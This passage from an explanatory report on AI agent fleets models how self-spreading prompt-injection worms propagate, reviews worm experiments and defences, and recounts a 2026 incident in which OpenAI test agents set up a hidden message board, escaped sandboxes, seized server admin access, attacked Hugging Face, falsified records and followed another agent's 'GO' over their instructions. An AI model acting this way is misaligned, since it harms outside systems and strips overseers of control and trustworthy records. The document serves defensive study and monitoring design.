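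z = 1 − exp(−Rz).

Protecting agents reduces R. If a share c of the agents is immune, only a share 1 − c of the worm's attempts reach an agent it can infect, so R falls to R(1 − c). This is below 1 when c is greater than 1 − 1/R.

| R | Share eventually infected | Share to protect to stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% |

Operators don't have to protect every agent against a worm, because the protected agents shield the rest. Partial protection doesn't have this benefit against a shared bug. If an operator patches 75% of its agents, an attacker can still compromise the other 25% directly.

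A worm with R above 1 can still die out by chance in its first few steps. With R = 2 and one agent infected at the start, this happens about one time in five under the same assumptions. A single failed outbreak is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

### Shared inboxes, repositories and marketplaces

Real agents are not all equally likely to contact one another. Suppose 990 agents each exchange messages with two others, while ten hubs, such as agents that manage shared inboxes, each exchange messages with 200. Each contact has a 20% chance of passing on a worm. The average agent has about four contacts, which suggests that R is 0.8 and the worm will soon die out.

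But the worm is much more likely to reach a given hub than a given ordinary agent. If the connections are random, about half of them lead to a hub, which has 199 other contacts. A newly infected agent therefore has about 100 further contacts on average, and infects about 20 of them. The worm spreads explosively until there are few hubs left to infect.

An operator that protected agents at random would have to cover about 95% of this population to stop the growth, but protecting only the ten hubs would also be enough. R among the remaining agents would then be about 0.1, because an infected ordinary agent has one further contact, which is another ordinary agent about half the time.

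A hub can also be a shared store where agents leave content for other agents to read. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of attacks, describes AgentHopper, a demonstration worm for coding assistants that used code repositories to persist and spread. A change made by one infected assistant could reach everyone who works on the same code. A skill marketplace gives an attacker similar reach, but the marketplace's owner can remove a malicious skill for all future users at once.

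On some hubs, an attacker can reach agents without a worm. Any post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, can reach any agent there. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that an attacker might do better to flood such a site with automated posts than to persuade agents to repeat a message.

### Two experiments from 2024

The first well-known agent worm was Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built in 2024 to attack email assistants. These assistants stored incoming messages and retrieved some of them when writing new ones. If a retrieved message was poisoned, the assistant could copy it into an outgoing email, along with private details from the victim's other mail, and so pass it to the next assistant.

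The researchers tested Morris II in a closed system with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one version compromised a new assistant with about one in five of the emails it generated. If every email went to a different, uncompromised and equally vulnerable assistant, R would depend on how many emails each compromised assistant wrote before someone cleaned it up. Three emails would give an R of 0.6, and ten would give an R of 2.

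In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested chains of agents that worked together on a document. When each agent saw only part of the conversation, an instruction that copied itself could still reach the later agents, while one that didn't struggled to get past the second agent.

In simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, a worm that started in one agent reached everyone in an average of 4.7 rounds in the smallest town and about 11 in the largest. A town five times as large took little more than twice as long to infect because the number of infections grew roughly exponentially at first.

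The agents in these towns recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. An ordinary version of the infection scored poorly on importance and died out after three rounds. The successful version manipulated the model that rated the memories into giving it the top score.

Lee and Tiwari tested several defences on the document-handling agents. Labelling messages from other agents cut the attacks' success rate by only 5% when used alone. Marking untrusted text with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once the researchers adapted them. Using both measures together stopped every attack tested, but the researchers wrote these attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might get through.

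### AgentWorm

These early tests used simplified assistants. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private network. They tried three routes (a web page, a malicious skill and a direct message) with three harmful tasks on five models, running each combination 50 times for a total of 2,250 trials.

A trial counted as a success only if the agent wrote the worm into its own standing instructions, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and passed the worm on during a routine conversation. This happened in 63% of trials. The rate ranged from 40% for agents running Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for those running MiniMax-M2.5.

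Letting an infected agent try up to three times to persuade its target raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. In 90 further trials, each with five restarts, no agent removed the worm by itself.

Zhang and colleagues then let the worm spread through chains of up to five steps, with 30 chains for each route.

| Route | Success in the main trials | Average steps completed, out of five | Success at each step |
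|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |
| Malicious skill | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |

The last two columns flatter the worm, because the chain tests used MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models.

The paper also estimates how the worm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. It assumes that each infected agent meets five others per cycle of interaction, and so infects between 2.0 (5 × 0.40, for Kimi-K2.5) and 4.2 (5 × 0.84, for MiniMax-M2.5) new agents per cycle. The paper calls these per-cycle figures R, but an agent can keep infecting others for many cycles. If owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, R over the whole infection is between 21 and 32.

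In this model, an agent can catch the worm again after its owner cleans it up, so the infection settles at a steady level instead of dying out. With 5% cleaned up per cycle, 95–97% of agents are infected at any time. With 50% cleaned up, R falls to between 1.6 and 2.4 and the infected share to 37–58%, so faster clean-up alone would not end the outbreak.

All these projections assume five contacts, a number the researchers did not measure. Many personal agents talk mainly to their owners. Zhang and colleagues also expect lower success rates on real networks, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice odd requests. Even so, at a 63% success rate, R exceeds 1 if an infected agent meets just two others before its owner cleans it up. At a 1% success rate, it would have to meet more than 100.

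The defences gave very different results. The researchers first added written warnings to the agents' instructions. On four of the models, general advice to be cautious cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. The strictest warning, which told agents never to change their own instructions at an outsider's request, cut it to 37%. In some failures, the agent found the warning and the worm in the same file and followed the worm's instructions because they were more specific.

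Restricting which commands an agent could run blocked the harmful task every time, so the official success rate fell to zero. But 75% of agents still wrote the worm into their instructions, and 70% still passed it on. An operator watching only for harmful commands would think the worm was gone, even though their agents could still infect agents elsewhere.

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm completely because it discarded any change to the agent's standing instructions. None of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the sandbox is also off by default.

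### Spread between frameworks

A worm that depended on one framework's quirks could not spread to agents running on other frameworks. Zhang and colleagues tried their worm on Hermes Agent, an independently developed framework. Hermes Agent's scanner blocked the original skill in every attempt, but an adapted version got past it and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

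Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, report that a worm spread between agent frameworks without any adaptation. They tested three open-source frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. Starting from one message, the worm completed a three-step chain within each framework and another that crossed between them. Nobody had to click or approve anything. The agents started up on a schedule, read their infected task files and posted messages that other agents then read.

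These results show that such spread is possible but not how often it succeeds. Zha and Wang report 100% success on two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they don't give the number of trials. Most of their other results are only yes or no, so R can't be estimated from these results.

In the permission tests, an agent with messaging turned off could still become infected but could not infect others. If only file writing was turned off, the agent could spread the worm but lost it at the next restart. Stopping the worm from both spreading and surviving a restart required turning off both permissions, and few useful agents could work without them.

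One proposed defence controls the order of an agent's actions. The software around the agent labels any file that contains outside text, or text the model wrote after reading such text. It refuses to load a labelled file into the model while the agent can take risky actions, and it blocks those actions after the model reads outside text directly. A proof shows that no worm can complete its cycle through files if the labels are complete and every action passes through the check.

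In tests on one framework, this blocked every attack while ordinary tasks continued, but the paper gives no figure for how many did. The defence could seriously disrupt the work of agents like the sales office's, whose job is to act on strangers' emails.

### Copies that change

A traditional computer worm copies its code exactly and usually works on any computer with the flaw it exploits. An agent worm needs a model to read its text, act on it and reproduce it. Models respond differently to the same text, and an agent may ignore it, lose it from memory or pass on a summary that no longer works.

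AgentWorm's direct messages weakened as agents passed them on. An instruction from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a colleague a few steps later. With the web page and the skill, infected agents only had to pass on a link or a recommendation, so each new victim got the original text.

In some experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the message changed but kept spreading. After several steps, a message promoting American dominance had become one about the Linux servers the agents ran on. An attacker gains little from a worm that loses its purpose. But the researchers also bred better messages with an automated process, which found some that agents copied word for word. Zha and Wang similarly used models to search for text that would keep its effect when agents summarised it.

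Changes in the text make some chains die out, but they also make the worm harder to catch by searching for a known phrase. More capable models may copy the text more reliably. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at ignoring attacks, but it reproduced them more accurately once compromised.

AI could make traditional worms more flexible as well. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm, tested on a contained virtual network, that uses a locally hosted model to work out a new attack for each computer it reaches. The worm breaks into the computers themselves, so its victims would not need to be running agents. Protecting agents from hostile text would therefore not stop it.

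### Models that resist and warnings that work

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that self-spreading messages are a real but currently limited threat. They first put an infected agent in a team of six that shared a coding project. A message advocating the dominance of AI over humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless messages, such as one about protecting whales, spread more widely. Both kinds spread much less when the infected agent could reach the team only through one intermediary.

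The researchers then built chains of up to ten steps. At each step, two agents met briefly and the software then erased their conversation, so the message survived only if the new agent had saved it in a file. The four messages in this test asked for actions ranging from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting the user's files.

Agents that had saved the message in their standing instructions infected 55% of the agents they met. Agents that had saved it elsewhere infected only 17%, mostly because they didn't mention it at their next meeting. Since 88% of infected agents were in the first group, the overall rate was about 50%, and the infection would grow if each infected agent met more than two others.

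These rates come from messages bred for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune, and its agents sometimes removed the message from their own instructions and warned the next agent. But newer or more capable models weren't always safer, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a job to do spread the messages less, largely because their work distracted them.

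In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves made agents almost immune, even to messages bred to overcome it. The written warnings tested in AgentWorm worked much less well. This may be because the two studies had almost no models in common, or because AgentWorm's warnings never mentioned self-spreading messages. AgentWorm also used routes that Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't test. Against the strictest warning, its malicious skill succeeded in 50% of trials, compared with 25% for the web page and 35% for the direct message. A warning takes little effort to add and is worth including, but an operator that lets its agents install skills shouldn't rely on it.

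### Influence without an instruction

Filters and warnings work only if there is something suspicious to detect. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler influence that relies on odd associations inside a model. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a preference for the number 613 makes the model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

The researchers told the first of six agents to love a particular number and to share that love along the chain. They discarded any conversation that mentioned the animal being tested, then measured how often the agents named that animal. With the most effective number, the first agent named the lion about 1,400 times as often as usual and the sixth about nine times as often. Some of this increase came from talking about any number. Compared with conversations about random numbers, the effect on the sixth agent was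 statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, scores on a test of common misconceptions were lower with numbers chosen to make the model less truthful than with numbers chosen to make it more truthful, by an average of 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. *Thought Virus*, the version listed for the ICML machine-learning conference, replaces "viral misalignment" in its title with a reference to spreading biases, which fits these results better.

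The influence faded at each step, so it would be unlikely to take over a long chain. Weckbecker and colleagues expect networks with a central hub to be more vulnerable, since every other agent is one step from the hub. The associations also differ between models. An agent running another model might repeat the number without picking up the bias, and still pass the number to an agent that would.

### From one session to the next

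An agent can also pass a compromise to its own later sessions, which raises R because infections last longer. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) studied this without an outside attacker in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. They gave an agent a harmful goal that it could not yet carry out, then started a new session with ordinary instructions and the same memory. Across 11 models and 20 scenarios, the second session carried out the harmful goal in 58% of runs. When the first agent's instructions described only what it valued and set no harmful goal, the figure was 18%.

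The researchers had to simulate the harmful goals, so these rates don't show how often agents would develop them, but they do suggest that clean-up is difficult. In one set of runs, 71% succeeded with no defence and 34% succeeded when a model checked each new memory. Removing the memory tool still left a rate of 11%, because agents saved their goals in ordinary files instead. Some goals survived 100 sessions of unrelated work. An operator that clears its agents' memories after an attack would have to search their files as well.

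### Outside the laboratory

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an agent worm spreading by itself outside a laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for one and found several attempts to start self-spreading messages, but no evidence that any had been very successful. They also built a local imitation of Moltbook, where their usual method failed to produce a message that spread. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and other posts diluted the message's effect. Only a hybrid attack that also used a conventional malicious script had moderate success.

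OpenAI's test agents influenced each other through a shared message board in July 2026, but Anderson notes that they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

A small outbreak could have gone unnoticed, because the published search covered only Moltbook, a public network, and many agents communicate through private company channels that outside researchers can't search.

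## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

A shared hub can help a failure spread even without an outside attacker. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but they installed software from the same internal server. About 1,200 found that they could exchange messages there, and about 700 joined the intrusion. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since late May but didn't connect them with the break-in until 20 July, a week after it ended.

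Most of the evidence comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the events from spring to late July and the company's response. OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research to study how the agents behaved. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mostly covers 7 to 13 July.

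### Isolated agents on one server

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. Agents often need extra software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal server running Artifactory, JFrog's package manager. The server could reach the internet to download packages. Many workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

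On 12 May, during an earlier training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. According to OpenAI, the agents needed only the shared credential to create this message board and didn't have to exploit a vulnerability. Someone checking only one of these agents would have seen it using a valid credential on an approved server.

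By 26 May the agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On 26 June they combined the shared credential with another flaw to gain administrator access to the server.

### Warnings from May to July

The table sets the agents' activity beside what people noticed at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first note on the server | No known alert |
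| Late May | Used the board and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent doing this |
| 26–27 June | Became administrators of the server | A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server, causing an outage on 4 July | OpenAI found the administrator access, rebuilt the server and removed the shared credential from new workloads |
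| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new board | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Had turned back to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI asked whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests |
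| 20 July | | The two companies found that they were investigating the same incident |

On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, the tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for open network ports. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. They apparently missed the administrator access that agents had gained the day before. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop, perhaps because a port sweep is unsurprising in a test of hacking.

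For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

The July outage revealed the administrator access. Responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw behind the takeover. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. The response leaders did not know how important the board was, although the team in May and the responders in June had seen agents using it.

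Removing the shared credential didn't solve the problem, because the agents still shared the server. The new board they set up on 8 July didn't need the old credential. Separate credentials would have made it easier to tell which agent wrote what, but wouldn't have closed this channel.

Erasing the messages also did not change the models. The model behind most of the later intrusion was an internal research prototype. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of its training to 11 June, when the first board was already in use. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels, which probably made them more likely to use such channels again.

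### From a message board to an intrusion

Within three hours of the first message on the main July board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR counts more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents by the end of 13 July. These totals exclude the May and June board, which OpenAI had erased.

Agents with impossible tasks were especially likely to look for help. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

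Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained them. METR and Redwood Research conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. In its first public account on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the aim as obtaining test solutions, but it acknowledged in its August summary that most agents already had the correct flag. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how agents got their flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

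On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked onto the public internet and posted them on the board. The next day the same agent found a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of other agents joined in. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that more than 90% of them took part.

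According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling machines across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many had already stopped by the time Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. A large group, including all the main coordinators, had stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why.

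Testing one agent at a time would probably not have revealed what the group could do. METR thinks the agents achieved things together that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even over a long run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

The agents also could not reliably tell who had the authority to give them orders. OpenAI describes one that paused because attacking Hugging Face seemed unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part. METR reports that the original instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw in the target program, though Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt.

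### Connecting the two investigations

Hugging Face detected the intrusion by combining several signals, using AI models to help separate real threats from routine noise. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

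By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that a swarm of AI agents had attacked it, but not which model they ran on. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer.

The alert of 19 July flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. OpenAI traced the activity to ExploitGym but saw no link to Hugging Face. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

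The companies would have connected the two investigations sooner if they had compared these details earlier. If Hugging Face had found the server's name by 17 July, they could have made the link when OpenAI first called.

Inside OpenAI, the sightings in May and the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all involved Artifactory. A single record of everything known about that server would have brought together the message board, the forbidden internet access and the administrator takeover before the tests restarted on 7 July. Responders would then have had good reason to treat the whole set of agents as the problem, not just the server.

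OpenAI also has monitors that read the reasoning its models write while they work, but these monitors were not running on the tests involved. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors it used in the investigation after learning what to look for.

### Stopping the whole population

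The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's credential stores and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. Agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left on the Artifactory server and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping only the agents that had attacked Hugging Face would therefore not have been enough.

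OpenAI's response on 20 July covered the shared systems as well as the agents:

- It blocked every new ExploitGym run.
- It disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created.
- It initially cut off all outbound network access for research workloads of this kind, including those that had done nothing wrong.
- It removed Artifactory from the environment completely.

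By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all workloads that used the prototype's model family, and had locked away copies of the models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. The first shutdown missed one little-used version from the same family, which OpenAI didn't stop until 29 July.

OpenAI could do all this because it controlled the models, the server and the tests. It could also retire the prototype without affecting customers, because the prototype had none. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already in public use, so switching it off would have affected customers who had nothing to do with the incident. The response still disrupted OpenAI's own work. The company paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

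### How far the case applies to ordinary fleets

The agents were unusual in having hacking tasks, very large reasoning budgets and reduced safeguards. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. But the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behaviour wasn't confined to the prototype. Some of the Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied private data into a public dataset.

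OpenAI says its production safeguards would have made a large difference. In its coding product, Codex, a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI ran this review system on a sample of records from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. In another preliminary test, OpenAI's production software and standing instructions made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

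OpenAI ran these tests itself, after the incident. They measure individual agents, whereas the intrusion depended on many agents sharing what they found. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly, there would have been seven attackers instead of 700. Seven agents might never have got a message board going, but a fleet 100 times as large would again contain about 700 attackers.

METR and Redwood Research did not assess the safeguards or OpenAI's response, and did not confirm the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account of the early alerts comes mainly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research counted the agents and messages using data supplied by OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report.

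The three-person outside team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of tokens long. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though it was one of the models under investigation. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the records, although every case the team found was a small and obvious test. To check for missing agents, the team traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders and estimated that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

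## Monitoring a fleet and the wider ecosystem

Fleet monitoring means comparing the records of many agents to find suspicious patterns in behaviour that looks normal in each agent alone. OpenAI's scattered alerts in 2026 showed that an organisation can easily miss such a pattern, even when it owns every agent involved. Monitoring a wider ecosystem is harder because different companies hold the records and have reasons not to share them.

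### From inventory to decision

Banks and online platforms have hunted fraud rings for years, although each member of a ring can pass for an ordinary customer. Stanley, in *Operation-Level Security for the Swarm Era*, proposes using their methods against coordinated groups of agents. Software puts events from separate systems into one format, looks for activity that seems to belong together, and gives each suspected group a score that changes as evidence arrives. An operator could monitor its own fleet in a similar way:

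1. List every agent, with its owner, model version, framework version, add-ons, credentials and the services it calls.
2. Record events in one format. Each record gives the time, the agent, the action, its target, and what the agent had just read.
3. Group the agents by everything they share. One agent belongs to many groups, such as all the agents on a model version and all those that read a certain web page.
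4. Test whether each group is behaving differently from its own past or from other groups.
5. Decide what to do about any group that fails the test.

Several kinds of joint behaviour are worth testing for:

- Many agents contact an internet address that none of them had used before.
- Agents that read a particular page start to behave differently from agents that didn't.
- Requests from seemingly unrelated accounts take the same path through a company's help desk, then all change course when staff block that path. Stanley considers this kind of synchronised change the strongest sign of central control.
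- Agents with the same add-on begin to call tools more often. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists tool-call frequency among signals that might predict failures, but as a subject for research, not a proven method.

The right response depends on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a delay would do. Stanley recommends responses that operators can scale up and reverse, because some suspicions will be wrong. Weak evidence might justify extra logging, while stronger evidence might justify a second check on risky actions. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a response has to come before the harm becomes irreversible, and a bank transfer may go through before an analyst can review it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary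 US guidance, therefore recommends choosing responses to particular scenarios in advance and building software that can carry them out automatically.

A language model that reads the records should come from a different family from the agents it monitors, as Anderson advises, so that one email is less likely to fool both.

Operators have little published evidence about what a fleet-wide attack looks like in the logs. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that attacked agents and released their code or data. Most tested single agents, and fewer covered complex groups of agents or long-running attacks.

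### Small shifts across many agents

Suppose an agent makes about 20 network requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, and an attack makes it send three more an hour. That shift of 0.3 standard deviations is too small to notice in one agent because its hourly count often varies by more than that.

An average over many agents varies less than a single agent does. If the agents vary independently, the average over n of them has a standard deviation, or standard error, of 10/√n requests, which is about 0.32 for 1,000 agents. If the attack affects them all, the average rises by three requests, or 9.5 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

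But agents in a fleet don't vary independently. A slow database can make them all retry their requests, and they are all busier on Monday mornings. A correlation of r between any two agents' ordinary noise multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (n − 1)r), the square root of the factor by which correlation raises the variance of a fleet's losses. At r = 0.01, the standard error for 1,000 agents is about 1.05 requests, so the same attack is only 2.9 standard errors above normal. The table shows this distance for other correlations.

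| Correlation of ordinary noise | Standard errors above normal, 1,000 agents | Standard errors above normal, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Adding agents hardly helps once the correlation reaches 0.01, because averaging doesn't remove noise that all the agents share. The operator can remove it by comparing two groups. Suppose only half of the 1,000 agents read a poisoned web page. If a busy Monday adds the same number of requests to both halves, subtracting one average from the other cancels the increase. The standard error of the difference is about 0.63 requests, so the attack stands out by 4.8 standard errors instead of 2.9. This works only if some agents have not read the page.

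Grouping also helps when an attack affects only a few agents. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 agents use an add-on that turns malicious and raises their traffic by 20 requests an hour, or two standard deviations of a single agent's traffic. The fleet average rises by only 0.8 requests, which is 2.5 standard errors even if the agents are independent. The average for the 40 agents rises by 20 requests, or 12.6 standard errors.

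But more groups mean more false alarms. An operator that tests 500 groups every hour runs 12,000 tests a day. If the alarm threshold is three standard errors and the noise is normally distributed, chance alone will set off about 16 alarms a day. A threshold of five standard errors would reduce this to roughly one a year, but the operator would then have only about a 2% chance in any given hour of catching an attack that stands 2.9 standard errors above normal. Averaging over four hours would raise the attack's signal to about 5.7 standard errors if the noise in one hour is unrelated to the noise in the next, but the attacker would have those hours to work in.

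### When a whole fleet changes for a good reason

Many changes that agents make at the same time are real but harmless. When a provider updates a model, every agent that uses it may start to behave differently within the same hour. Princeton University researchers tested 14 models and found that newer ones were not always more reliable. They warn that an update can change an agent's behaviour in ways that its accuracy scores don't show. Other harmless changes look even more like attacks, such as when every agent contacts the same new address because a software supplier has moved its download server.

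Suppose a fleet has 50 legitimate joint changes and one attack in a year, and the test detects them all. Only one alarm in 51 comes from an attack, so staff may soon stop taking alarms seriously. If they can match 48 of the 50 legitimate changes to a calendar of planned changes, one in three of the remaining alarms comes from an attack.

A calendar of updates can also help attackers, because operators may mistake the effects of an attack for those of an update. LiteLLM's users would have expected their software to change after any update, including the malicious ones of March and October 2026. To tell the two apart, an operator can install an update on 5% of its agents first. If the other 95% also change their behaviour at the same time, the update is not the cause. If only the 5% change, the operator can examine the new behaviour before updating the rest.

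The operator then has to measure its agents' normal behaviour after the update, and a small attack could go unnoticed during that time. The operator also needs the model provider to announce updates, because it can't put an update it doesn't know about on a calendar or try it on 5% of its agents.

### Who can see what

In an ecosystem, no single organisation has all the records that these tests need.

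| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything its own agents read and do, if it keeps the logs | Other operators' agents |
| Model provider | Text that all its customers' agents send to its models, and the replies | Agents on other models, and much of what happens after a tool call |
| Cloud host | Which customer runs which machines, and where they connect | What the agents are trying to do |
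| Tool provider | Requests to its service from every customer's agents | What an agent read before it made a request |
| Internet scanner | Installations that anyone can reach, as in the OpenClaw counts | Agents on private networks |
| Government | Its own networks, and what companies report | Most of the rest |

If one hostile email hijacked agents at thousands of companies, their model provider might notice the same paragraph arriving from thousands of accounts, and their database provider might notice a burst of similar changes. Either could raise the alarm, but would need the operators' logs to confirm that the email caused the changes.

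Even an organisation with a wide view can miss an attack if it judges each record separately. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. It divided the work among many Claude agents so that each agent's task looked legitimate on its own.

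The sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the operation in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. Pooling records over time and across accounts therefore exposed the operation, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the attackers' use of Claude, so it would have missed any part of the operation that ran on another company's model.

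Model providers cannot monitor an openly available model that an operator runs itself. Cloud hosts may then be the outside parties best placed to do so. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a review of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes access to cloud computing and hardware as a significant source of information about who is using computing power and for what. It also warns that determined attackers can get around most ways of monitoring the ecosystem.

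### Identifiers and registries

A tool provider that receives 1,000 strange requests needs to know whether they came from one agent or 1,000, and whom to contact. It can tell how many agents sent them if each agent has its own identifier, and it can look up whom to contact in a registry that links identifiers to operators.

In August 2026, NIST argued that every agent should have a unique identifier tied to the user or system that operates it. Many vendors were already building registries of such identifiers. In 2025, Cisco's research and development arm, Outshift, had announced AGNTCY Agent Identity, a framework that issues and checks credentials for agents.

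Standards are less advanced than the products. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking industry how to identify agents inside a company and what information their identities should contain. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists established standards that their project is considering, including OAuth and OpenID Connect. In March the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that agents' identity and access systems were still maturing, and that users expected more of them than companies had deployed. In October NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on agent identity. None of this work is binding, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators' expectations and purchasing rules.

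Singapore AISI found in July that developers agreed most on identity credentials, but that agents followed identification norms unevenly. Some popular agents ignored "robots.txt", the file that specifies what automated visitors to a website may access. Tools for detecting and correcting harmful behaviour were less mature. Most monitoring was done inside individual systems, although standards for agents' event records were emerging. Of the five steps above, companies had started on the inventory, but a common record format across companies was still some way off.

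Even universal identifiers would have limits. A hijacked agent keeps its genuine identifier, just as it keeps its genuine credentials, and someone who runs malicious agents has no reason to register them honestly. Identifiers would mainly help investigators quickly reach the operators of hijacked agents.

### Reporting incidents and sharing threats

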